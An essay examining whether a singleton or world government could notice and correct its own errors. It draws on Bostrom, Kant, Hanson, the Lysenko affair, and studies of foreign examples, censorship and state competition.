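# Whether a Singleton or World Government Can Correct Its Own Errors

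## What a singleton is and what correcting an error requires

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). The best-known kind is world government, one political authority over all of humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces proposals for one to ancient times, and many of its modern advocates wanted it mainly to end war.

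Critics have mostly feared tyranny, but a related worry is about mistakes, including honest ones. States sometimes keep ruinous policies for decades, and neighbours help end them by doing visibly better, taking in refugees, or invading. A singleton would have no neighbours, so it would have to find and undo its mistakes alone, and stay able to do so for as long as it lasted.

### Two powers, many forms

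The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In Bostrom's definition, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It must control everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies that it could reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

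Bostrom's examples include more than governments. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than the best humans) could also be one if nobody else were strong enough to thwart it, as could a human mind running on a computer and enhanced to the same level. He also includes cases with no ruler. All advanced cultures might converge on the same values, or a moral code might spread by its own incentives. Under such a code, followers would favour other followers, and once enough people followed it and could check on one another, the holdouts would do better by joining. If the code prescribed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton.

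Unlike a dictatorship, a moral code of this sort has no ruler whom someone might persuade or outlive. The incentive that spread the code also discourages correction, because the first person to see that it is wrong loses everyone else's favour if they stop following it.

A singleton can be diverse inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose people are independent and have their own goals, and he allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its aims. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, so that people hardly noticed it in daily life. He warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a habit of expanding their own powers. Even if big organisations learn badly, it doesn't follow that every singleton would, because only some singletons would be big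 organisations of the familiar kind.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone could have shared, and this is the case for wanting one. He also thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might then last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

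A singleton's power to prevent threats does not entirely rule out correction. Bostrom's definition requires only that the agency have this ability, and it may seldom use it. A world republic whose voters dismiss the government every few years stays supreme throughout, because the office continues when its holders change. Correction is more difficult when the singleton itself is the mistake, since undoing it would mean dissolving the supreme agency, which by definition nobody could do against its will.

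### Five things a divided world does for a failing state

Bostrom states the main objection himself. Smaller units such as states can also go bad, he writes, but if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad: "All the eggs are ..." Today's world is multipolar, meaning that it has several independent powers at the top. Bostrom names five processes that limit the damage in a multipolar world when one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system.

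- Competitors may overtake it.
- Other states may invade or intervene.
- Some of its people may emigrate.
- Technology and science from elsewhere may filter in.
- More flourishing societies may serve as a model and an inspiration for reform or revolution.

He says none of these would operate in a bad singleton. He answers this problem in one parenthetical sentence, suggesting that a good singleton might deliberately keep an "internal ecology" of different societies and regions to reduce the hazard.

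The five processes have different effects. Emigration rescues the people who leave, but the regime may survive. Invasion removes rulers whether or not anybody has learned anything. Foreign technology makes a bad system more bearable, which might prolong it. Being overtaken gives rulers a motive to change. The foreign example shows their subjects that something better exists and roughly what it looks like.

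The reply in parentheses is therefore only a partial answer. Regions that differ could learn from one another's examples, exchange inventions, take in one another's migrants, and compete for people and trade. But they could not invade a failing centre, because an agency that its regions could overthrow would not be a singleton. Regional differences also expose regional mistakes, but if the centre imposes the same rule everywhere, there is no region where people live without it to compare against. And the variety would last only as long as the centre chose to keep it.

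Bostrom's contrast between good and bad singletons also leaves out one that means well but is wrong. He says a bad singleton would lack the five processes and a good one would have the remedy. But a benevolent world government with a mistaken theory of agriculture also has no foreign harvests to compare with its own, and it may see no reason to maintain regions that farm in ways it believes to be harmful.

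### Five steps of correction

"Correcting an error" covers several jobs, and an order can be good at one and hopeless at another. It helps to separate them:

1. Notice the error.
2. Have an alternative to compare with it.
3. Decide to change.
4. Replace the policy, the rulers or the rules.
5. Remain able to do all this again.

Suppose an education ministry switches a country's schools to a worse method of teaching reading. For anyone to notice, someone has to test the children in a way that allows comparison with earlier years, and head teachers and inspectors, who may prefer to soften the results, have to report them to the ministry.

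A fall in the scores is only weak evidence against the new method, because the test may have become harder or the pupils may have changed. Stronger evidence would come from a comparison with a province that kept the old method, or with a neighbouring country where children of the same age read better. Without a comparison, the ministry can always reply that reading is difficult and that the scores would have been worse under the old method.

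Next, someone with authority has to decide whether to correct the error. That person may be the minister who introduced the method and built a career on it, and good evidence alone does not give the minister a reason to admit the mistake.

Replacement can mean changing the policy, the person in charge, or the law. The ministry may only need to bring back the old method, which means buying new books and retraining teachers. If the minister refuses, voters or parliament may have to replace the minister. Karl Popper's test of democracy was whether people have the power to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. If the fault lies in the law that lets one minister prescribe a method for every school, that law has to change.

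A country can correct an error and still lose some of its correctability, the lasting capacity to notice errors, find something better and change accordingly. Suppose a new minister, embarrassed by the affair, makes the old method compulsory in every province and stops publishing test scores. The children are better off, but the next mistake will be harder to see, and no province will be doing anything different.

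Strength at one step does not make up for a missing one. A government with excellent statistics cannot correct its errors if it has no way to remove a stubborn minister, and neither can a government that holds regular elections but has no idea what else to try. If a world ministry ran the schools in the example, the country next door could no longer serve as a comparison. If the ministry also prescribed one method everywhere, neither could the dissenting province. Parents and voters might still be angry, but they would have a much weaker case for changing the method.

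### Kant's objection

The classic statement of the fear is in Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*. Kant concedes that independent states with no federation to keep the peace are in a condition of war, but he thinks this is better than a merger of all states under one power that outgrows the rest and becomes a "universal monarchy". He argues that laws weaken as a government extends its range, so that "a soulless despotism, after uprooting the seedlings of good, collapses into anarchy." Despotism, in his view, brings peace by sapping everyone's energies. He wants a peace that rests on lively competition among those energies, and he recommends a federation of free states.

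According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant considered a world republic the ideal demanded by reason, but his objection to universal monarchy combines two conflicting fears, that the government would have too much power and that it would have too little. Scholars disagree about what he objected to. Pauline Kleingeld and Arthur Ripstein think he opposed creating a world state by conquest, rather than the world state itself.

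Bo Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, rejects that reading. Kant accepted that most civil societies began in violence and thought they could improve anyway, so a violent origin cannot be his objection to a world state. In the eighteenth century, "universal monarchy" could also mean any supreme power over all the others, whether or not a monarch held it. Fang then asks why Kant expected single states to reform themselves step by step but did not expect this of a world state, which is very nearly the question of whether a world state can correct its errors. Fang pieces together an answer from several of Kant's essays. A ruler with rivals needs wealth to be strong, and so must leave people enough freedom to trade and, in time, to think and argue in public. The ruler of a world state would have no rivals and so would not face this pressure. People also join in public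 argument when they can see their own interests at stake, and a world state's decisions would be too distant or too abstract for most of them to care.

In terms of the five steps, rivals give the ruler a reason to decide, and an attentive public notices errors and pushes for change. The claim about the public has some evidence behind it. Fang cites a systematic review which found that people take less part in politics in larger municipalities, though extrapolating from a large town to a planet is a big leap. Fang also concedes that better technology could solve the problem of governing at a distance. That would not improve Kant's world state, because without weak laws its despotism would last instead of collapsing into anarchy. The result would be close to the permanent singleton that Bostrom thinks possible.

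A more concrete version of the objection is often attributed to Kant. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2008) describes it this way: other states can remove a tyranny, or its victims can flee abroad, but under a world government neither would be possible, and rebels would have nowhere to hide and no outside support. Kant's lines on soulless despotism make none of these points, but the argument is good and overlaps heavily with Bostrom's list.

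The same essay gives a reply from the political theorist Daniel Deudney, who argues that rulers have always used foreign threats to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent, and that a world government would have no such threats to point to. Kant, by contrast, thought the danger of war restrains despots, because they need productive subjects. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger is a historical question. According to the Stanford entry, Deudney has since turned against the top-down world state and now favours a federal order of mutual restraint.

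### Critics and defenders today

Present-day critics have extended the argument about despotism to whether a world government could learn. Ilya Somin, in the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*, objects that nobody could leave such a state and that it could not learn from the achievements of others. A forum post titled *Singleton* treats the same difficulty as a problem of evidence. It asks whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France nearby, and whether the Eastern bloc regimes would have fallen if so many of their people had not left. The post offers Tokugawa Japan and the heartland of the Roman Empire as societies that changed with little outside contact, but concedes that neither fits well because history has no good example of a large, isolated and recent democracy. Based on an informal look at the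 record, it finds dictatorships less stable than people assume, though most of those dictatorships also had neighbours.

Defenders answer that a well-built world order could correct itself as democratic states do, through elections, courts and open argument. *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think* (Koenig-Archibugi 2025), an essay republished by Democracy Without Borders, comes closest to testing this. Koenig-Archibugi trained a machine-learning model on data from nearly two hundred countries over several decades to find which demographic, cultural, economic and political features best predict that a democracy will survive. He then applied the model to a hypothetical state containing the whole world. The predicted chance that this state would stay democratic in the long run was rather high, and similar to the average for countries that were democratic at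 some point since 1900.

This estimate is a real answer to people who say that a world democracy would be bound to collapse into tyranny, but it is weaker evidence about error correction. It starts from a world state that is already democratic and measures survival, which bears on whether people can go on replacing their rulers. It doesn't measure whether they would notice a bad policy or have anything to compare it with. The data also come from countries that all had neighbours. If foreign examples, pressure or places of refuge helped some of those democracies survive, the model counts that help towards the survival of a world state, which would have none. But foreign interference has also brought democracies down, and a world state would be free of that, so it is hard to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

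## What competition between states corrects, and what it costs

Competition from neighbours can correct a state's mistakes in two ways. The government may fix what it is doing wrong, as when a ministry that keeps losing engineers to the country next door raises their pay. Or the failing state may shrink or vanish while better-run ones take over its trade, people or land. The second way doesn't require anyone in the failing state to learn anything. If merchants move their business to ports with honest courts, more of the world's trade comes under honest courts, even if no corrupt port reforms.

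Replacement of this kind is a form of selection, which requires that states differ, that the differences affect which of them grow, and that the winners keep or pass on whatever made them win. A singleton would end this selection among states, so its designer needs to know how well it works now.

### Hanson's argument about rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that governance has been moving to larger scales for centuries. He thinks policy on pandemics, finance, schools, nuclear power and aviation already converges across the world because policy-makers increasingly belong to one global elite and are reluctant to stray far from its consensus. If so, the world could lose some of the benefit of competition between states even while separate states remain.

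He then says that the biosphere and industries with many diverse firms go on accumulating innovations, while individual organisms, firms, software systems, legal codes and empires tend to decay.

His clearest mechanism comes from software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, mostly haphazardly, separate parts come to depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, so the program changes less. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but the owners of a large system almost always eventually discard it and write a new one. He thinks the same happens to law, and he treats the emperor Justinian's simplification of the Roman legal code as this kind of reorganisation.

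Most things that decay belong to a larger system that doesn't. Organisms die, but the biosphere continues because others take their place. Individual firms slow down, but an industry with many firms keeps innovating. If a world government decayed, there would be nothing to replace it. Hanson implies this last point without stating it, and ends with questions, including whether keeping global institutions very simple and modular would be enough.

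### Whether firms and empires are good analogies

The evidence from firms is mixed. Hanson concedes that firms' death rate does not seem to depend on their age, which is odd if they decay as animals do. Older firms do grow more slowly. They might be decaying, or they might already sell to most of their possible customers. A government that covers the whole planet can't expand either, so its lack of growth alone wouldn't show whether it still corrects its mistakes.

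Empires are a closer comparison to a world government, and they do seem to rise and fall. Hanson later cited a 2023 survival analysis of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which he takes to show that ancient states decayed with time. But most of those states had neighbours. Some fell because they had weakened, some because an enemy had grown stronger, and many for both reasons. A world government might decay just as fast but survive because it had no rival to conquer it, which would be worse for correcting errors than a collapse.

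The software argument holds up better because it doesn't rely on rivals. Any set of rules that people keep amending for centuries is likely to get tangled, including a world legal code. Replacing a tangled system doesn't require a rival, since the organisation that owns an old program often writes the new one. But it does require an owner who is outside the system and free to discard it. For a world government, that owner would have to be its citizens, or some body acting for them, with real power over the agency at the top.

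Hanson's list of things that improve also includes the biosphere. Earth has only one biosphere and no replacement for it, but its parts can be replaced. So his argument is strong against a world government that runs most things itself, but much weaker against one that does a few things and lets regions, cities and firms compete over the rest. Even then, the central army, courts and constitution would have no competitors.

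### The danger of a competent world government

Hanson later came to worry about the opposite case, a competent world government. He invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to reach them. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he argues that existing kinds of government can't run a whole world well, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. Futarchy might be able to, and the results would then depend on the goals people voted for.

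Suppose the government's goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased. Hanson writes that it might be very good at preventing rivals while slow cultural changes shrank humanity comfortably towards extinction. In terms of the five steps of correction, it would be very good at noticing when a policy failed to serve its goal, but it would have no comparable way to discover that the goal was wrong.

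A companion piece, *Dangers of Competent Governance*, suggests that past governments left room for competition partly because they were too weak to manage most of life. Stronger governments would produce more extreme results, good and bad. Hanson thinks this wider range of results would do more good than harm in the long run, after a painful transition, but his argument depends on there being many societies.

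Suppose ten societies each try a new form of government, the results follow a normal distribution, and the others can copy the winner. On average, the best of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the spread doubles the gain from copying. A single world government makes only one attempt, so its expected result is the mean however wide the spread, and a wider spread makes the possible disaster bigger. This comparison assumes that the worst of the ten societies cannot ruin the other nine.

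### Divided Europe and unified China

Historians have long credited Europe's rise to its division. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* that modern growth became possible because no empire after Rome managed to unite most of Europe. Joel Mokyr stresses that division gave thinkers freedom, because they could move when one ruler turned against them and still reach readers across the continent. Mokyr's mechanism requires several jurisdictions with a shared intellectual life, but it doesn't require them to fight each other.

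*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) offers a formal model and a good deal of data. The model's continent is a line with people spread evenly along it, ruled by either one emperor or two rivals. Each ruler chooses where to put a capital and how much to spend on an army. The army's cost rises with the square of its size, and its strength falls with the square of the distance from the capital. Invaders may strike at one end of the line or at both. Rulers want as much revenue as possible after paying for the army, but if too small a share of the continent is safe, the people revolt.

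With no invaders, the emperor spends nothing on defence, while the two rivals arm against each other even though both would gain by cutting back. When the danger from outside is serious, the emperor protects just enough people to prevent a revolt. The rivals already have armies and may protect more people. A severe threat from one side favours an empire, which can use the whole continent's resources to defend one frontier. Threats from two sides favour division if armies lose strength quickly over distance.

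To test the part about unification, Ko and colleagues used decade-by-decade records of Chinese history from 220 BC to AD 1839. China suffered about 2.5 nomadic attacks per decade on average, and nearly all its serious threats came from the northern steppe. Each additional attack in a decade was associated with a long-run rise of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability that one regime ruled China. The immediate effect was the opposite, because attacks tended to break up whatever order existed. These results concern why China was unified and don't measure the effects of unification.

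The evidence on consequences is more descriptive:

| | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per person in 1750, grams of silver | 11.8 | 58.0 |
| The same tax as a share of bare subsistence | 6% | 27% |
| Wars before 1750 with estimated deaths above five million | 5 | 2 |

The Chinese paid much less for government and fought fewer wars, but some of those wars were catastrophic. During the Mongol conquest, between 1223 and 1292, the population fell by roughly 30 million, to 75 million. After Rome fell, Europe had only one continent-wide collapse like this, the Black Death. Ko and colleagues also compared the two regions when both had empires (before AD 400) and when both were divided (400 to 600), and saw no visible difference in how much their populations fluctuated. The difference appeared only after China had settled into unity and Europe into division. This makes a purely geographical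 explanation less likely, although population figures this old are rough, and the economists themselves call the death tolls highly speculative.

They conjecture that these collapses repeatedly destroyed technical knowledge, which people then kept mostly in their heads, and that this helps explain why China did not industrialise first. This is a plausible account of resilience, but it is not evidence that good institutions spread from one European state to another, which the argument that competition corrects errors requires.

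The model does not count straightforwardly against world government either. A world government would face no outside invaders, so in the model it would keep all of the empire's savings without being exposed to invasion. But a ruler without rivals would still provide only the minimum that keeps people from revolting. Rebellions and political collapses would remain possible, and there would be no rival state keeping an army ready for its own reasons.

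Chinese history also complicates Hanson's claim about replacement. One authority ruled the whole country for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800, but dynasties fell and others rebuilt the empire. The Ming, who expelled the Mongol Yuan dynasty in 1368, rose through internal rebellion. A unified order can therefore get new rulers without a foreign conqueror, but the fall of the Yuan may have reduced the population by up to a quarter.

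### How often states die

Selection by conquest requires that some states disappear. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Her *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) reports that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently during that period.

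There were about a third as many states then as now, perhaps 65, so each had about a 0.5 percent chance of dying in a given year. At that rate, a government with a ruinous policy would have had roughly one chance in ten of losing its state within twenty years. Badly run states may have faced worse odds, but Fazal argues in *State Death in the International System* (2004) that location mattered most, and that the states most at risk were those caught between two rivals. Each rival feared that the other would seize the land in between, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone.

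Conquest can remove a state that is trying to correct itself, as happened to Poland. Its parliament adopted a reforming constitution in 1791, and within four years Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what remained of the country. About half of the states destroyed by force since 1816 were later restored, so conquest often failed to replace them permanently.

The threat of conquest may have done more to correct states' errors than conquest itself. Japan's rulers rebuilt their army, schools and tax system in the late nineteenth century largely because Western powers could force terms on them. Counting only the states that ceased to exist misses reforms like these.

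Outright conquest has been rare since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990 and failed. Fazal attributes the rarity of conquest to a norm against taking territory by force, which states wrote into the UN Charter and the United States helped to enforce. Invaders have more often replaced a government and left the borders alone, as Vietnam did when it invaded Cambodia in 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge.

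Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that secure borders free the leaders of weak states from having to defend themselves. Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on taking Zaire's wealth for himself partly because he did not need a strong army to protect its borders. He ruled for more than thirty years, until rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda drove him out in 1997. A ruler like Mobutu at the head of a singleton would have the same security, and there would be no neighboring states to back rebels against him.

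A designer who gives up conquest would thus give up a mechanism that had largely stopped working and had never selected very well for good government. Trade, migration, intervention and the example of more successful societies have continued without it. The norm against conquest may not last. Schultz's *Holding the World Together?* (2025) examines how Russia's war in Ukraine, China's rise and American retrenchment could destabilise borders, and Fazal's *Conquests Are Back* (2025) describes the norm as crumbling. If conquest returns, its record gives little reason to expect that good institutions will benefit.

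### Wars, arms races and black balls

Competition also selects for things that nobody wants. Bostrom points out that we have no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressure to produce desirable results. The states that survive a century of wars may be the ones that tax and conscript hardest, and Europe's tax figures are consistent with this. A singleton could change what succeeds, for example by stopping anyone from gaining land or resources by force. Hanson judges societies partly by whether they are biologically adaptive, so he has more reason than Bostrom to trust the outcome of rivalry.

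Competition may also end in a singleton. The rival kingdoms of ancient China fought until one, Qin, conquered the rest in 221 BC. Bostrom worries that a state or small group could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. A singleton that people created beforehand might share the benefits more equally.

The most serious objection to relying on competition is that some mistakes leave no competitors to learn from them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.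 Even a ban on nuclear physics would have failed, because students shut out of their field would have worked out the secret and other countries would have discovered it independently.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable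 to be confident that it is false.

If he is right, ten societies trying ten different policies is no longer an advantage, because the worst of them can ruin the others. A world government's special advantage is against dangers that come from rivalry, such as an arms race in which whoever strikes first wins. At the peak of the Cold War there were 70,000 nuclear warheads, and neither side could safely disarm alone. A world government might not stop home-made bombs, because that requires policing inside each country, which it could neglect and separate states could in principle manage.

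### Whether competing states can correct their own system

Some supporters of world government answer the charge of lock-in by arguing that states are already locked into an arrangement they cannot change. Each state has to arm because the others do, since one that stops risks conquest, and no great power will hand its weapons to an authority above it. Everyone can see that the system is wasteful and dangerous, and many can describe a better one, but nobody has the authority to adopt it. The rival rulers in Ko and colleagues' model are in the same position.

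The obstacle the argument describes is real but not immovable. Nuclear stockpiles have fallen by more than four-fifths from their peak, partly through treaties between rivals. The norm against conquest is a bigger example, since states changed one of the oldest rules of their system without creating a government over themselves. That correction took two appalling world wars and a dominant power willing to enforce the result, and the norm could still break down.

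The two kinds of lock-in also differ in how they can be reversed. States that stay separate can still form a world government later, if they survive that long, but a world government could restore independent states only by choosing to give up its own supremacy.

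## Replacing the example of rival societies

A society that does visibly better than its neighbours can change them without threatening them. This demonstration effect works in two ways. Rulers may learn that their system is falling behind and copy what works elsewhere, or their subjects may learn that life could be different and demand change. The designer of a singleton has to replace both effects, and needs to know how much change each has caused, because a substitute that informs a few rulers might not inform their subjects.

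### What rulers learned abroad

In December 1871 several leaders of Japan's new imperial government left the country for almost two years. Iwakura Tomomi led about fifty officials through the United States and Europe, with a similar number of students and attendants. They hoped to revise the unequal treaties that Western powers had imposed on Japan, but failed. They had more success with their other aim, which was to study how Western countries worked. They toured American schools, went down a coal mine near Newcastle and inspected an arms factory, and the mission's secretary published five volumes on the trip. One of the leaders, Kido Takayoshi, concluded that Japan had to modernise at home before it could compete abroad.

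The treaties already gave Japan a motive to reform. Through the mission, Japan learned practical details, such as how a working school or shipyard was organised. Some of the foreign advice was dangerous. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, urged another of the leaders to concentrate on military power, and the military empire that Japan later built ended in ruin in 1945.

China's leaders had seen much less of the world. Only 200,000 Chinese people travelled abroad between 1949 and 1978, according to the South China Morning Post's *Over 40 years of diplomatic drama, a rising China opens up*. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming the country's dominant leader, sent the vice-premier Gu Mu to five West European countries to study how capitalists managed an economy. Gu's report to the party leadership strongly influenced the decision to open the country to foreign technology. Vogel (2013)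 recounts in *Deng Xiaoping and the Transformation of China* that Deng himself made five trips abroad in the fourteen months from January 1978.

In October 1978 Deng told West German journalists that China was at least ten years behind the developed countries, and perhaps fifty in some areas. In the same talk, published as *Carry Out the Policy of Opening to the Outside World*, Deng (1978) added that China must never waver on the socialist system and public ownership. He judged China's technology and living standards against those of foreign countries but did not let anyone judge the party's right to rule that way.

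The influence of rival societies is harder to establish in the Soviet case. Mikhail Gorbachev visited Canada in 1983, when Aleksandr Yakovlev was the Soviet ambassador there, and the University of Toronto's *Visit of Mikhail Gorbachev to Canada, 1983* notes that Yakovlev later became one of his closest advisers. But in a retrospective in *Russia in Global Affairs*, Gorbachev traces his "New Thinking" in foreign policy to Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell, the anti-war movements and a commission on common security under the Swedish politician Olof Palme. These sources supplied arguments, which a world state could still produce if it let people publish them. However, Einstein and Russell wrote outside the Soviet Union, where its censors could not stop them.

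In all three countries the foreign example had been visible for years before it led to deep reform. The shogun's government sent missions to the West in the 1860s, but the major reforms came after its overthrow in 1868. China's reforms came after Mao died. Western shops were about as full in 1975 as in 1985, when Gorbachev took power. The example supplied an alternative, but somebody willing to use it had to take power first. Historians also remember these cases because reform followed, while rulers who went abroad and learned nothing are easier to forget.

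### A banned science that survived abroad

Foreign societies can also preserve an answer that a government has suppressed. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, led a school that denied the existence of genes and held that farmers could change the traits plants pass on by "retraining" them. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how he won official support during the food crisis of the early 1930s. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed new crop varieties, and Lysenko promised to do it in two or three.

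Soviet police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he starved to death in prison. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Only eight of the 56 speakers had defended genetics. Officials then closed laboratories, destroyed textbooks and mutant strains, and dismissed or demoted several thousand people.

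Genetics research continued outside Moscow's control. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian geneticist working in the United States, had already translated one of Lysenko's books so that colleagues could judge it. After James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in Britain in 1953, even Soviet scientists in other fields could see that Lysenko was wrong. In 1955, more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership demanding an end to his dominance. Genetics returned to general teaching only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had protected Lysenko, fell from power in 1964, sixteen years after the ban.

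Soviet biologists also had plenty of evidence against Lysenko at home. His method of chilling seeds before sowing had proved laborious and sometimes harmful by 1935, and some breeders went on using genetics while publicly crediting him. Soviet biology might therefore have recovered without foreign help, but biologists would have had to rebuild genetics from what was left instead of taking up a science that others had kept improving. If Lysenko's supporters had controlled every university in the world, scientists would probably have discovered the double helix much later.

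Military rivalry protected some Soviet scientists. Party ideologists planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military value of nuclear research prevented it. Leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes later signed the letter against Lysenko. A government without enemies would have less reason to tolerate physicists whose work conflicted with its ideology. But the Cold War had also helped Lysenko by making geneticists with friends in the West look disloyal.

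### What television did in East Germany

Most East Germans could watch West German television, and many scholars assumed that seeing Western living standards had eroded their support for the regime. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this in *Opium for the Masses* and found that West German television had increased support for the regime.

People who already disliked the regime may have been keener to watch West German television, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would not reliably show its effect. But hills and distance kept the signal from most of the Dresden district. In a survey of 3,564 mostly young people in eight districts, taken between November 1988 and February 1989, 64 percent of respondents in Dresden never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the other districts. Dresden was otherwise similar to the rest, and East Germans rarely moved house, so Kern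 and Hainmueller could treat living there as almost random and estimate the effect of television on people who watched it only because they lived where they could receive it.

Watching West German television raised East Germans' support for their regime by roughly 0.2 points on a four-point scale, or 11 to 15 percent. The most likely explanation is that it made life less dull. Viewers' satisfaction with their leisure rose by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Their attachment to West Germany fell by about half as much, and that drop was not statistically significant. Applications for exit visas fit the same pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had 6.0 new applications per thousand residents a year, against 2.8 in counties with at least some. When residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, local party officials pleaded with the authorities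 to leave it standing. They reported that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave.

The survey left out older people, and officials vetted its questions. A bigger limitation when applying the result to a singleton is that people in Dresden, who couldn't watch West German television, still knew that West Germany existed and applied to move there in large numbers. The comparison therefore measures the effect of seeing a richer society on television, not what would have happened if no such society had existed.

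Television does not seem to have spread the revolution either. The Monkey Cage (2011) describes a later article in which Kern matched counties that had reception with similar ones without it, and found no support for the view that Western broadcasts helped the 1989 protests spread. Meeting Westerners in person may have mattered more. East Germany made visits from the West easier after 1972, but restricted travel more tightly in some districts than in others. The districts with fewer restrictions received more visitors, and in the transition to democracy they had more protest and gave the Communists fewer votes.

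### An uncensored internet in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave randomly chosen students eighteen months of free access to tools for getting past the state's internet controls. Nearly half never used the tools. Almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

For four months, the researchers also encouraged some of these students to visit Western news sites. The students kept reading them after the encouragement ended, and about 23 percent of those newly exposed later paid to keep their access. They became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. On a combined ranking of knowledge, attitudes and intentions, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

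More of the students planned to leave for graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest. Under a world government they could not leave, and it is hard to know whether they would push for change or lose interest. They also passed on little of what they learned. If a student had read about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

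For a designer, the main lesson is that opening the archives or the internet is not enough if nobody looks. Yang told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look." But the experiment mostly tested outside reporting on China rather than the example of a better society. Chen and Yang cite work by Huang and Yeh suggesting that foreign articles about life in other countries may even improve Chinese readers' view of China for a while.

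### Why a successful neighbour is not enough

Comparisons between countries give the demonstration effect more support. In *Diffusion Is No Illusion* (2006), Daniel Brinks and Michael Coppedge found that countries' levels of democracy tended to move towards those of their neighbours. Also in 2006, Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward found that a country was more likely to become a democracy if its neighbours already were. Ilya Somin writes in an essay for the Cato Institute that democratisation in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire Latin America in the 1980s.

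When neighbouring societies change at about the same time, it is easy to mistake a common cause for imitation. The Eastern European regimes fell within months of one another partly because Gorbachev would not send troops to save them.

North Korea shows how little a good example can achieve. South Korea's income per head is more than twenty times higher by most estimates, and a famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people in the North. Both the public and the rulers have had some contact with the outside world. Smugglers bring in South Korean dramas, Kim Jong Il toured Shanghai in 2001 to see the results of China's reforms, and his son Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland. Even so, the regime has allowed only limited reforms and punishes people severely for watching the dramas.

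One plausible reason is that the North's rulers fear the comparison. If their country became more like the South, its people might ask why it should remain a separate state. East Germany became part of West Germany within a year of opening its border. A prosperous neighbour of the same nation can therefore make rulers less willing to reform. The rulers of a singleton would at least not have to worry about being absorbed by a rival.

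### Comparisons without outsiders

A world government would have no foreign states to learn from, as Japan did through the Iwakura mission. It would have to draw comparisons from its own regions, the past or models. Someone other than the officials being judged has to control each comparison, and the comparison has to be able to show an alternative to the central order itself as well as to particular policies.

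**Comparison regions** come closest to a foreign country because real people live in them. Using more regions makes a policy's effect detectable sooner. Suppose a central farming rule cuts harvests by 10 percent, while weather and luck make each region's harvest vary by about 15 percent from year to year. With one region exempt from the rule and one similar region under it, the expected gap would take about eighteen years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. With ten of each, it would take just under two years. This assumes that the regions are otherwise alike and that their luck is independent.

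The centre could easily spoil such a comparison by giving its favoured method the best land or extra money. On the second day of the 1948 meeting, delegates visited Lysenko's own experimental station to admire a branching wheat that other breeders had failed to bring into use. A designer could guard against this by having someone independent choose the regions, or by drawing them by lot, and by having outsiders measure the harvest. In China's local policy trials, the authorities largely make these choices themselves.

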